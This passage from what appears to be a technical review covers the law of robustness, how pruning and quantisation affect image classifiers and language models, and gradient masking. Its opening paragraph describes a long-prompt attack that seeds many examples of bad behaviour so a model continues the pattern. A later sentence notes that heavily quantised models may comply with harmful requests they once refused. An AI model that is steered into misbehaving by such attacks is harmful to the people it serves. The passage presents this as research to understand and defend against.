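A related attack works on a trained model without changing its weights. The attacker fills a long prompt with examples in which the model appears to behave badly, and the model tends to continue the pattern. Howe and colleagues cite Anil and colleagues (2024), who found that the attack is more successful with longer prompts and often works better on larger models.

The likely reason is that larger models are better at learning from examples in the prompt, even misleading ones, as in the hindsight neglect task. Larger models also often accept longer prompts, which lets an attacker include more text. Howe and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether the number of bad examples causes the effect or whether models built for long prompts are easier to manipulate in general. If the number of examples is the cause, limiting prompt length would offer some protection for models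 of any size, but many people want large models to accept long prompts.

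## Does robustness need more parameters than accuracy does?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting a training set smoothly (with a low Lipschitz constant) can take far more parameters than merely fitting it. This suggests why larger networks often resist adversarial attacks better, but smoothness is not the same as resistance to attack. The number of parameters needed also depends on the effective dimension of the data, which is known only roughly.

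### Why fitting noise makes a function steep

If two training inputs lie 0.1 apart and are labelled +1 and −1, a function that fits both must change by 2 over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 20. Inputs this close usually share a label when labels follow a real pattern, but labelling errors randomly give some of them opposite labels.

Random points tend to be farther apart in high dimensions. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, almost all random points will be at least 1 apart. A function can then fit any labels by placing a wide, gentle bump over each point, with a height equal to the label.

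This construction takes n(d + 1) parameters for n points, because each bump needs the d coordinates of its centre and a label. A function with only p parameters can store about p/n coordinates per point. Dropping the others multiplies the distances between points by about √(p/(nd)), so the bumps must be steeper by a factor of about √(nd/p). The law of robustness implies that no other design can do much better.

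### The law and its proof

For a function f with p parameters, trained on n examples with d-dimensional inputs, the law is

Lip(f) ≥ C × (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant and C is a fixed number. The noise level σ² is the average squared error that even the true rule would make, and ε is how far the training error falls below it. A function can get below the noise level only by fitting some of the noise.

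The law assumes that the weights are limited in size and that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function gives nearly the same output for nearly all inputs. On a sphere in a high dimension d, the output of a function with Lipschitz constant L typically differs from its average by only about L/√d, which is 0.018 for L = 1 and d = 3,072. If all pictures together satisfied isoperimetry, no smooth function could tell cats from trucks. The theorem therefore allows the data to form several clusters and requires isoperimetry only within each one.

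The proof is simplest for a function that must match random labels of +1 and −1 exactly. Leaving out constants, it goes as follows.

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing any data. By isoperimetry, it cannot often output +1 and also often output −1. At least one of the two has a probability below about exp(−d/L²).
2. Draw n examples. If both labels are common, the function must give its rare output on a sizeable share of them. The chance that it fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
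3. Now take a class of N such functions. The chance that at least one of them fits is at most N × exp(−nd/L²), which equals exp(ln N − nd/L²).
4. This chance is tiny unless ln N is at least about nd/L². A class that can fit the data therefore needs L to be at least about √(nd/ln N).
5. A network with real-valued weights can compute infinitely many functions. But if we lay a fine grid over the possible weights, every network is close to one on the grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of weights, so ln N is about p times a logarithmic factor.

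### CIFAR-10 as an example

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training pictures of d = 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. Suppose a network has a single output that tells animals (+1) from vehicles (−1), and each picture is scaled to length 1. If we ignore the constant, the noise factor and the logarithms, the law gives these lower limits.

| Parameters | Parameters per training picture | Lower limit on the Lipschitz constant |
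|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 30 | 10 |
| 11 million (about the size of ResNet18) | 220 | 3.7 |
| 154 million | 3,072 | 1 |

With a Lipschitz constant of 10, a change one tenth as long as the picture could move the output from +1 to 0, the boundary between the two answers. With a constant of 1, the change would have to be at least as long as the picture.

The table shows how the limit varies with size, but its values are too high. Since ε cannot exceed σ², the noise factor ε/σ is at most σ. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. At that rate σ is about 0.36, which lowers the limit of 10 to at most 3.6. The constants matter even more, since one version of Bubeck and Sellke's theorem divides the limit by 100. For the smallest network in the table, that leaves a limit below 0.1,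 and any useful classifier would be steeper than that anyway.

The dimension is also uncertain. Most combinations of 3,072 pixel values look like static, and real pictures vary in far fewer independent ways, such as lighting and pose. With fewer dimensions, a smooth function can vary more from one typical input to another, so the rare output in step 1 becomes less rare. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were 30, the limit would reach 1 at 1.5 million parameters instead of 154 million.

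Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues on adversarially trained MNIST classifiers. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For an assumed effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law predicts a threshold of roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. This is closer than the 60,000 given by the old rule of one parameter per example, but Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

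Bubeck and Sellke suggest that a robust ImageNet classifier may need 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times more than the robustly trained networks of the time had. This range assumes that the data have an effective dimension of roughly 700 to 7,000. They also cite a published estimate of about 40, which would lower the threshold to 560 million parameters, a size such networks had already reached. They doubt that the published estimates suit their theorem, because data packed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. Even so, a prediction that varies this much with the assumed dimension is poor evidence that ImageNet classifiers are too small to be robust.

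### Size alone is not enough

The law's condition is necessary for smoothness but not sufficient. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, showed this with two simplified models of a two-layer network. They measured sensitivity, which is how strongly the output responds to the worst small change in a new input, with the change measured relative to the input's length.

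Bombari and colleagues proved that, for many common activation functions, the sensitivity of a random-features model, which trains only its second layer, grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of training examples, however many parameters it has, provided the training set is not too large for the input dimension. They also studied the neural tangent kernel, which approximates how a network behaves when training barely moves its weights. If its activation function treats positive and negative values alike, its sensitivity falls to about √(nd/p), which matches the law's limit, so extra parameters can help this model even though they don't help the random-features model.

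Extra parameters can also make a model less robust. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) calculated the error that adversarially trained random-features models make under attack. The data followed a linear rule, in some cases with noise. Under weak attacks, moderately overparameterised models could do best, but adding parameters beyond a certain point increased the error. Under strong attacks, models of every size did worse than one that always predicted zero.

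This is consistent with the law, which applies only to models that fit the noise. A small model that ignores the noise can be smooth. Hassani and Javanmard point out that a robust model may need to fit the training points less closely to do well in the area around them. Their result may not carry over to ordinary networks, which train all their layers. In Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, robustness improved when the network and the training data grew together.

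Bubeck and Sellke likewise suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments by Rice and colleagues in which early stopping improved robustness. The law applies only when training error falls below the noise level, which probably excludes most language models. A model that sees its text about once has a loss that stays above the irreducible error, the equivalent of the noise level. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the law may help explain why language models generalise, since they have the capacity to reach almost zero training loss, but models trained this way don't reach it. The law is more relevant to later training that repeats a small set of examples many times.

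### Steepness and accuracy under attack

The Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest place anywhere in the input space, even if no real picture lies near it, so a network could have a very high constant and still be stable around every test picture. The constant also depends on the scale of the output. A classifier chooses the label with the highest score, so multiplying all its scores by 10 leaves every label unchanged but makes the constant ten times as large.

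To avoid the problem of scale, von Berg and colleagues use class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest one that gets a different label. They prove a similar law, that a classifier that fits noise needs about nd parameters to be stable. They also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each network got at least 99% of the training pictures right, then attacked each picture with increasingly large changes until its label changed. The average distance rose with width before levelling off. However, the fully connected networks got only about 50% of CIFAR-10 test pictures right, so their results are little evidence about good classifiers. The average can also be high even when many pictures are very easy to attack.

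*The Cost of Robustness*, by Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), examines how many parameters a network needs to give the right label everywhere within a fixed distance of each training point. Without that requirement, about √n parameters can be enough to memorise n labels. The same number is enough when the distance is very small, which for CIFAR-10 means less than a ten-millionth of the greatest possible distance. At half the greatest distance, some datasets with inputs of CIFAR-10's dimension need at least 768 units in the first layer, or about 2.4 million weights. Robustness therefore needs more parameters by this measure too, at least in the worst case.

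### Beyond isoperimetry

Real data may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues prove a lower limit of about √(n/p) for any data in a bounded region, which is weaker than Bubeck and Sellke's by a factor of √d. For CIFAR-10, it falls to 1 at 50,000 parameters. They conclude that a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for some data, and note that networks with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. Bubeck and Sellke's law would also allow this if the effective dimension were about 20, so the observation does not settle the question. Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, prove another lower limit but also do not establish what would be enough.

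Wu and colleagues also prove a limit of about n^(1/d) that applies however large the network is. If n points fill a region with d dimensions, the typical gap between neighbours is about n^(−1/d), so adding points brings those with different labels closer together. They suggest that using less training data might sometimes improve robustness, but this seems to be poor advice for image classifiers. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the limit is 1.004. Even with 15 dimensions, the limit is only about 2, and doubling it would take nearly 33,000 times as many images.

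None of these limits directly concerns error under attack on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two for squared error. Suppose the noise level is 0.25, the training error is 0.09, the Lipschitz constant is 1 and the attacker can move each input by 0.1. The training error under attack is then at most (√0.09 + 0.1)², or 0.16. On new data the error is at least 0.25, because nobody can predict the noise. A smooth function that fits noise can therefore look more robust in training than it is.

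More and colleagues use this gap to derive lower limits on the Lipschitz constant. For all smooth functions together, the limit is again about n^(1/d). For functions with low error under attack, it also depends on how far the attacker can move the input. This second limit applies only if ε exceeds a multiple of n^(−1/d). For CIFAR-10 at its full dimension, n^(−1/d) is about 0.996, and ε cannot exceed 1, so the limit probably does not apply there. Neither limit includes the number of parameters without a further assumption such as isoperimetry, so this work does not show that larger networks have lower error under attack.

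### What counts in a pruned or quantised network

In Bubeck and Sellke's proof, the limit depends on N, the number of different functions in the class. The proof uses the number of parameters only in step 5, to estimate N. Bubeck and Sellke show that the number of parameters does not determine the limit in general by constructing a family of functions with a single parameter. That parameter can take an enormous range of values, each selecting a function from a list long enough to fit almost any labels smoothly. Kim and colleagues' result for plain memorisation also requires each parameter to hold a lot of information. For 50,000 two-way labels, √n is about 224 parameters, but the labels contain 50,000 bits, so each parameter would need at least 224 bits.

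This matters for compression because pruning removes parameters, while quantisation keeps them but allows each one fewer values. Bubeck and Sellke give a formula for networks in which most weights are zero, and von Berg and colleagues note that their version covers quantised networks. The following comparison is my own derivation, not a result from either paper.

There are at most 2^k different files of k bits, so ln N is at most k × ln 2 for networks stored in such files, and the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant is proportional to √(nd/k). A pruned network's file must also record which weights remain, which takes about 4.7 bits per remaining weight if one in ten remains. The table applies both ways of counting to a network with 154 million parameters, with the limits scaled so that the original network's limit is 1.

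| Version | File size in megabits | Limit if parameters count | Limit if functions count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 2,464 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% of weights pruned, 16 bits | 319 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 616 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Pruned and quantised | 134 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

The proof implies that the limit depends on how many functions the network can represent, in which case going from 16 to 4 bits per weight doubles it. If the limit depended only on the number of parameters, quantisation would not change it. The real increase may be less than double, because some of the 16 bits may make almost no difference to the network's output. Counting functions also gives networks with equal file sizes the same limit. For example, a network with 154 million 4-bit weights would have the same limit as one with 38.5 million 16-bit weights, since both take 77 megabytes.

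Choosing which weights to prune after training does not avoid the limit, because the count already includes every possible choice. Similarly, Bubeck and Sellke conclude that a larger teacher can improve a distilled student's limit only by a logarithmic factor.

Compression raises the limit but does not necessarily make a particular network steeper. The original may already be far above the compressed version's limit, and the law then allows steepness to stay the same or even fall. Compression may also stop a network from fitting the wrong labels in its training data, and the law would then no longer apply.

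## What does an image classifier lose when it is compressed?

A compressed image classifier usually keeps nearly all of its average accuracy. It tends to lose accuracy on rare or ambiguous pictures and on pictures unlike the training data, and some kinds of compression also make the network easier to attack. How much it loses depends heavily on the method, and some pruned networks handle corrupted pictures better than the originals.

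### Errors that the average hides

Even without compression, two networks trained from different random weights disagree on some pictures. In a 2019 study, Sara Hooker and others trained 30 networks for each compression method and pruning level to separate this variation from the effect of compression. *Measure Twice, Cut Once* (2021) reports that compression in that study lowered accuracy on some classes while overall accuracy held up. The pictures most affected were often atypical or noisy ones that people also find hard to classify.

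Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, applied this approach to CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. They trained ResNet18 networks to recognise blond hair, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. They also used two methods to round trained networks to 8 bits. For each picture, they checked whether the compressed networks' most common answer differed from that of the uncompressed networks.

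| Version | Average accuracy | Pictures whose most common answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 94.73% | – |
| 50% pruned | 94.81% | 638 |
| 70% pruned | 94.44% | 990 |
| 90% pruned | 94.07% | 3,229 |
| 95% pruned | 93.39% | 5,057 |
| 99% pruned | 90.98% | 8,754 |
| Rounded to 8 bits, two methods | 94.65% for both | 404 and 414 |

As pruning increased from 50% to 95%, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, but the number of pictures whose answers changed rose eightfold. The networks got only about half of these pictures right, no better than guessing between two answers. Many were probably borderline cases before pruning, and *Measure Twice, Cut Once* cautions that not every such picture is a problem.

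Rounding weights to 8 bits did much less damage than pruning. It cuts memory to a quarter if the original weights have 32 bits, and it changed fewer than half as many answers as 70% pruning, which saves slightly less memory. The comparison is not quite fair to pruning, however, because each pruned network had its own training run, whereas rounding came after training. Ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for some of the answers that changed under pruning. Even 30% pruning, which did not reduce accuracy, changed 555 answers.

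Hooker and colleagues reported that 95% pruning raised the rate of false positives (people wrongly labelled blond) by 49.5% among men but only 6.3% among women. These are relative increases, and the absolute increases, calculated from the original error rates, are more mixed.

| Group | All errors | Non-blond people labelled blond | Blond people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.4% → 3.0% | 0.9% → 1.4% | 62.7% → 67.9% |
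| Women | 7.2% → 8.9% | 4.1% → 4.4% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| Young men | 2.3% → 2.5% | 0.8% → 0.9% | 60.5% → 66.0% |
| Older men | 2.5% → 3.7% | 1.1% → 2.3% | 66.9% → 71.5% |

The 49.5% rise among men amounts to less than half a percentage point. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both men and women, and the share of blond people missed rose more among women. The clearest difference is by age, with errors rising by 49% among older men and 8% among young men. The uncompressed networks already missed 63% of blond men, so pruning made an existing failure worse.

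Longer training might have reduced the differences. Hooker and colleagues trained their networks for about 16 passes through the data. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), which also used ResNet18 and CelebA, trained for 20 to 100 passes because longer training improved accuracy and reduced bias.

### Why rare groups lose more

*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), a study of speech models, cites a two-part explanation by Tran and colleagues of why compression reduces accuracy more for some groups than others. The first part is that groups differ in how close their examples are to the boundary between labels. Suppose compression can shift the difference between a picture's "blond" and "not blond" scores by up to 0.5. A picture with a difference of 3 keeps its label, but one with a difference of 0.3 may not. The classifier will therefore lose more accuracy on a group with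 more pictures near the boundary.

The second part concerns gradients, which measure how sensitive a group's loss is to small changes in the weights. When training has minimised the average loss, the groups' gradients, weighted by group size, add up to zero. If one group makes up 1% of the data and another 99%, the small group's average gradient must be 99 times as large as the other's and point the opposite way. A small change in the weights can then affect the rare group's loss far more than the common group's. The change could raise or lower the rare group's loss, but retraining after pruning reduces the average loss, so it mainly repairs the damage to the common group.

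### How far pruning can go before corrupted pictures suffer

Hooker's 2019 study also tested corrupted pictures, from ImageNet-C. Gradually pruning a ResNet50 lowered accuracy on these by as much as 40%, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed high, according to *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021).

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, measured how much of a network they could remove before its error rose by more than half a percentage point. They trained each network, removed the least important weights, retrained it in full and repeated the cycle. The table gives the results for the method that removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. The last column averages the results over corruptions of medium severity.

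| Network | Training data | Prunable share, ordinary pictures | Prunable share, corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |

VGG16 must keep 19.1% of its weights, instead of 2.0%, to handle corrupted pictures as well as it did before pruning. WRN16-8 needs few extra weights even though it is somewhat smaller than VGG16, so parameter count does not explain the difference. The type of corruption also matters. ResNet20 tolerated JPEG compression about as well after pruning as before, but almost any pruning pushed its error over the limit on pictures with three kinds of random noise.

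Removing whole filters, the units that detect local patterns in a convolutional network, was harder still. On ImageNet, ResNet18 could lose only 13.7% of its weights this way before its error on ordinary pictures rose too far, and 13.5% before its error on corrupted ones did. So little pruning was possible in either case that the small gap between these figures does not mean filter pruning is safer.

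A large fall in the prunable share can reflect a small loss of accuracy. Corrupted images raised ResNet20's error, and pruning added at most about 2 percentage points to that increase when it removed single weights, and 3 points when it removed filters. These losses varied more between runs as pruning increased. On noisy images, the pruned networks' answers also matched the original network's more often than those of a separately trained, unpruned network did.

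### Pruned networks that did better

Diffenderfer and colleagues disputed that pruning must make networks more fragile. They pruned five kinds of network by 50% to 95% with six methods and trained five copies of each combination on CIFAR-10, making 750 pruned networks. They tested these on ordinary pictures and on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with the same kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C.

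Of the two traditional methods, one removes weights gradually during training, and the other removes them in one step after training and then trains the network briefly again. Both reduced accuracy on corrupted pictures, especially at high pruning levels. Two others, based on the lottery-ticket experiments, train the network fully, prune it, return to an earlier point in training and train fully again. These rewinding methods improved accuracy moderately but consistently on both ordinary and corrupted pictures. The last two methods leave the random starting weights unchanged and use the training data only to choose which to keep. They improved accuracy on corrupted pictures the most, but were sometimes slightly less accurate on ordinary ones.

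Part of the gain from rewinding may come from extra training, since rewound networks go through several full training runs. *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022) also separates pruning's effect on training from the effect of having fewer weights. But extra training cannot explain the gains from methods that leave the weights unadjusted, and Diffenderfer and colleagues say it is unclear why only certain methods work.

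Diffenderfer and colleagues attribute the earlier negative results to unsuitable methods and to networks without enough spare parameters. The choice of method probably explains the conflict with Hooker's 2019 study, which used gradual pruning. It does not fully explain the conflict with Liebenwein and colleagues, who retrained in full from the current weights after each round of pruning. Their procedure is almost the same as one of the rewinding methods that did well for Diffenderfer and colleagues.

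The size of the original network may explain more. ResNet20 has only about 270,000 parameters, so it can spare few of them. The studies also measured different things, so both results could hold for the same network. Diffenderfer and colleagues averaged accuracy over 15 corruptions, so a gain on blur could make up for a loss on noise. Liebenwein and colleagues found the prunable share for each corruption separately, and a loss of more than half a point on any one of them counted against the network.

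Diffenderfer and colleagues' experiments show that pruning can leave a network's resistance to corruption intact. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so they don't show that the same methods would prevent the losses on ImageNet. The risk is greatest when weights are cut from a trained network once and the network is retrained briefly, which is the procedure that takes the least computation.

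### Pruning a network that has memorised wrong labels

Pruning can also improve accuracy on ordinary pictures by making it harder for a network to memorise errors in its training data. This is a form of regularisation, which means restricting a network to discourage overfitting. But the benefit does not grow steadily with more pruning.

He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after replacing 20%, 40% or 80% of the labels with wrong ones. They removed a fifth of the remaining weights at a time and retrained after each cut. As pruning increased, the networks went through four phases:

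1. With light pruning, the network still fits all the labels, and its test accuracy hardly changes.
2. Near the interpolation threshold, it can still fit most of the wrong labels, but test accuracy falls.
3. With heavier pruning, it can no longer memorise the wrong labels, and test accuracy rises, sometimes well above the original level.
4. With extreme pruning, it loses useful information too, and accuracy collapses.

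This is the double descent pattern from earlier experiments on network size, but with the network shrinking instead of growing. It appeared even when the researchers removed weights at random. When more labels were wrong, test accuracy fell at lighter pruning and took heavier pruning to recover.

He et al. restored the deleted weights of a heavily pruned network and continued training it, and the network overfitted badly. This suggests that having fewer weights had limited memorisation, and it is evidence against the idea that pruning helps by leading the network to a flat minimum. *Pruning's Effect on Generalization* likewise found that the regularisation added by pruning is important when labels are wrong.

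In these experiments, the effect of moderate pruning depends on the phase, which explains why one study might report that it helps and another that it hurts. The experiments used far more wrong labels than the roughly 3% estimated for widely used datasets, so we should expect smaller gains from pruning in practice. Removing the wrong labels would also address the problem more directly.

### Rounding and unfamiliar pictures

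Older studies mostly concern pruning, while newer ones pay more attention to quantisation. *Recti-Q* (2026), a study of vision systems for robots, quantised networks after training and tested them on ImageNet-C and on PACS, which shows the same kinds of object in different visual styles. The quantised networks kept high accuracy on familiar pictures but lost disproportionately more accuracy on both tests.

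*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) reports that quantising vision-language models, which match pictures to text, consistently lowered their accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and difficult natural photographs. But it appeared to improve their accuracy on images with artificial noise, blur and weather effects. The paper suggests that rounding makes a model less sensitive to fine detail. Noise disturbs that detail and blur removes it, so a model that relies on it less should cope better with both. Recognising an object in an unusual style may require the same detail.

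The two studies found different results for artificially corrupted images, perhaps because they tested different kinds of model. An ImageNet-C score for one quantised classifier is therefore a poor guide to how another will perform. Both studies found that quantisation reduces accuracy when the style of the picture changes. Such changes are closer than computer-generated noise to what a deployed system is likely to meet.

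Networks of the same design can also react very differently to rounding. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) examined a method that rounds the weights in advance and chooses the rounding grid for internal values while the network is running. Some ResNet18 networks failed badly and others did not. Before rounding, the fragile network highlighted in the study already did worse than a more stable one on many kinds of altered picture. Testing a network on such pictures before compressing it might therefore give early warning of failure, though a comparison of two networks is weak evidence.

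### Concentrated weights and adversarial attacks

Early studies disagreed about whether pruning makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Liebenwein and colleagues list two in which pruned networks were at least as robust as the originals, and three in which they were less robust. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) suggest why some kinds of compression would help an attacker. A layer is easy to compress if a few neurons or directions account for most of its effect, and an attacker can aim at those few.

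A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. The Frobenius norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

| | Spread-out matrix | Concentrated matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Frobenius norm | 2 | 2 |
| Numbers needed to store it | 16 | 8 |
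| Typical stretch of a random input | 1 | 1 |
| Largest stretch | 1 | 2 |

The concentrated matrix takes half the storage because it is the product of a four-number column and a four-number row. Both matrices scale random noise by the same amount on average (as a root mean square). But an attacker who changes the input by 0.1 can change the output by 0.2 with the concentrated matrix and by only 0.1 with the other. Compression of this kind could therefore make a network easier to attack without changing its resistance to random noise.

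The difference multiplies from layer to layer if the sensitive directions line up. Ten concentrated layers could stretch an attack by a factor of 1,024, while ten spread-out layers would not stretch it at all. If one layer's sensitive output falls in a direction that doesn't affect the next layer's output, the attack has no effect.

Barsbey and colleagues' bound for a single layer is

largest stretch ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) × (√h/k) × Frobenius norm

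Here h is the width of the layer, k is the number of dominant singular values, and ε is the share of the sum of all singular values contributed by the others. β is the difference between the largest and the kth singular values, divided by the largest. The k dominant values add up to (1 − ε) of the total, and each is at least (1 − β) times the largest, so the largest is at most (1 − ε)/((1 − β)k) times the total. The total is at most √h times the Frobenius norm.

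For the spread-out matrix, with k = 4 and both ε and β equal to zero, the bound is 1, which is exact. For the concentrated matrix, with k = 1, the bound is 4, twice the true value. The Frobenius norm, which no singular value can exceed, gives a tighter bound of 2. The bound for a whole network is the product of the bounds for its layers, reduced according to how poorly the layers' sensitive directions line up. A similar bound covers layers in which a few neurons have most of the weight.

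These are upper limits, so a higher value does not prove that a network is easier to attack, and the argument depends on the experiments. In the simplest one, the researchers trained a network with 400 hidden units on MNIST, adding a penalty that concentrated its singular values while keeping the Frobenius norm fixed. As the penalty increased, they could prune more of the network without losing accuracy on ordinary digits, but accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks also lined up with the dominant directions, as the theory predicts.

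The researchers found the same pattern in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 when they concentrated the weights in a few filters, and also in two other network designs and on two other datasets. The attack could change each colour value by at most 2 out of 255 for networks with ordinary training, and by at most 8 for those with adversarial training from the start. Adversarial training made all the networks more robust, but the compressible ones were still less robust than the others. The weakness also carried over when the researchers reused a network trained on CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10 by training a new last layer.

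Most of these experiments compare two differently trained networks rather than one network before and after compression. In the pruning experiment, the compressible ResNet18 was never more accurate than the unpruned ordinary network, on clean pictures or under attack. But the ordinary network lost accuracy faster as the researchers removed filters, and the compressible one was considerably more accurate after heavy pruning. A developer who must prune heavily may therefore be better off with the compressible network.

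The theory covers low-rank approximation and the removal of whole neurons or filters. It does not cover quantisation, which can round weights without concentrating them in a few directions. It also does not imply that all pruning is harmful. Barsbey and colleagues cite work by Feng and colleagues in which moderate sparsity improved robustness and only excessive sparsity made the network fragile.

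### Attacks without useful gradients

Quantised networks sometimes appear to resist attacks better than the originals. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025) cites an ImageNet study in which networks with fewer bits were more resistant to adversarial attacks but less resistant to natural corruption. The greater resistance to attacks may be misleading, because rounding can make a standard attack fail without making the network harder to fool.

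Suppose a network rounds its activations, the values passed from one layer to the next, to multiples of 0.1. An activation of 0.23 becomes 0.2, and so does 0.231. The slope is zero, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. But 0.26 would round to 0.3, and many such jumps together could change the label. This effect is called gradient masking, and *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes it as a source of false security.

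Rounding only the weights does not have this effect, because the rounded weights are still fixed numbers and the output still responds smoothly to the input. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) found no apparent gain in robustness from rounding weights alone, but signs of gradient masking when activations were rounded too. Against networks with one-bit weights and activations, an attack that needs no gradients was more effective than a standard gradient-based one.

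Another gradient-free attack often failed on the fully quantised networks, but where it succeeded, it needed much smaller changes to the input than the gradient-based attack. This gradient-free attack estimates slopes from small changes to the input, so the same flat steps probably caused its failures. A single gradient-free attack is therefore not enough to rule out masking.

*Defensive Quantization* (2019) shows how to recognise the problem. It reports tests of two adversarially trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, both rounded to 2 bits. An attacker has full access to the network in a white-box attack, but not in a black-box attack.

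| Function applied before rounding | Accuracy under white-box attack | Accuracy under black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh, which flattens out at large values | 71.0% | 61.6% |
| ReLU6, which cuts values off at 0 and 6 | 48.9% | 59.4% |

An attacker with full access to a network can always reuse the adversarial images from a black-box attack, so a competent white-box attack should leave accuracy no higher than the black-box attack does. The tanh network's accuracy was 71.0% under white-box attack but 61.6% under black-box attack, which shows that the white-box attack was poor and that the network's true white-box accuracy is at most 61.6%. The ReLU6 network showed no sign of masking and was slightly less robust than the full-precision version. The study concludes that simple quantisation does not improve robustness and can reduce it.

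### Keeping robustness while compressing

The most direct way to protect a compressed network against corrupted pictures is to include them in retraining. Liebenwein and colleagues added nine kinds of corruption to the training and retraining of ResNet20, then tested it on other kinds. It could safely lose about 85% of its weights, as many as an ordinarily trained network tested on clean pictures. But for some of the unfamiliar corruptions, the safe limit was much lower or varied widely between runs. The familiar and unfamiliar corruptions also came from the same four broad types (noise, blur, weather and digital damage), so the protection might not extend to other types.

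Diffenderfer and colleagues combined pruning with training on altered pictures. One network with 96% of its weights removed classified 91.24% of CIFAR-10-C pictures correctly, over 2 points more than an unpruned network of a different design with the same kind of training. A group of six pruned networks, with members selected according to the type of picture, scored 92.75% and took up 53.6 MB. The previous best network scored 92.17% and took up 94.1 MB. These results compare different networks, not the same network before and after pruning, and the memory savings depend on hardware or software that can store and skip the zeroed weights efficiently.

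Several research groups have developed methods that consider resistance to adversarial attacks when choosing which weights to remove. Sehwag and colleagues, for example, treat that choice as an optimisation problem with robustness as part of the objective. Studies of individual methods have reported benefits, but Barsbey and colleagues note that newer benchmarks show at best marginal gains over simply removing the smallest weights.

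Barsbey and colleagues propose changing how pruning is shared among the layers. Removing the same share of filters from every layer can leave some too narrow to pass on the information that later layers need. They instead let every layer lose the same share of its total filter weight, so layers with more concentrated weights lose more filters. During training, they also penalise differences in size among the largest 5% of filters, because their bound rises when one filter dominates the rest. On a ResNet18, the two changes together preserved far more accuracy under pruning, both on clean images and under attack.

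For quantised networks, *Recti-Q* keeps the rounded weights unchanged and trains a small extra component that, just before the final classification, corrects the errors introduced by rounding. This substantially improved accuracy on ImageNet-C and PACS while keeping most of the space saved by 4-bit storage.

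## What does a language model lose when it is compressed?

A compressed language model usually scores about as well as the original on standard tests, but it answers some questions differently. Rounding weights to 8 bits tends to do little harm. At 4 bits and below, some models comply with harmful requests that they used to refuse, some produce garbled text, and others hardly change. The rounding method can matter as much as the number of bits.

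### Answers that change while the score stays level

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 test questions correctly. After compression, 5 of its right answers become wrong and 5 of its wrong answers become right. The score is still 70, but 10 answers have changed. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call such changes flips. In their main comparison, which used seven standard tests, six ways of quantising a model changed its accuracy by no more than 2 points but flipped up to 13.6% of its answers. Only GPTQ at 8 bits caused almost no flips.

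A model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, but the gains and losses nearly cancel because rounding changes wrong answers more easily. As with borderline pictures in an image classifier, it mostly changes answers where the top two options were close. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's first choice led its second by an average of 0.76 in probability when the model was right, but only 0.43 when it was wrong.

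For example, one 4-bit compression method changed 8.7% of the right answers and 16.9% of the wrong answers that the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave on MMLU. At these rates, if a model starts with 55 right answers out of 100, about 5 of them become wrong and about 8 of the wrong answers change. If the changes were random, a third of those 8 would become right, but Dutta and colleagues say the true share is usually higher. If it is half, the model loses 5 right answers and gains 4, so its score falls by only 1 point.

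The average loss on ordinary text can hide changes in the same way, because rounding makes some tokens more probable and others less. Pruning also causes flips. As the researchers removed more of the last layers or more individual weights from the 13-billion-parameter model, flips rose steadily while accuracy barely changed.

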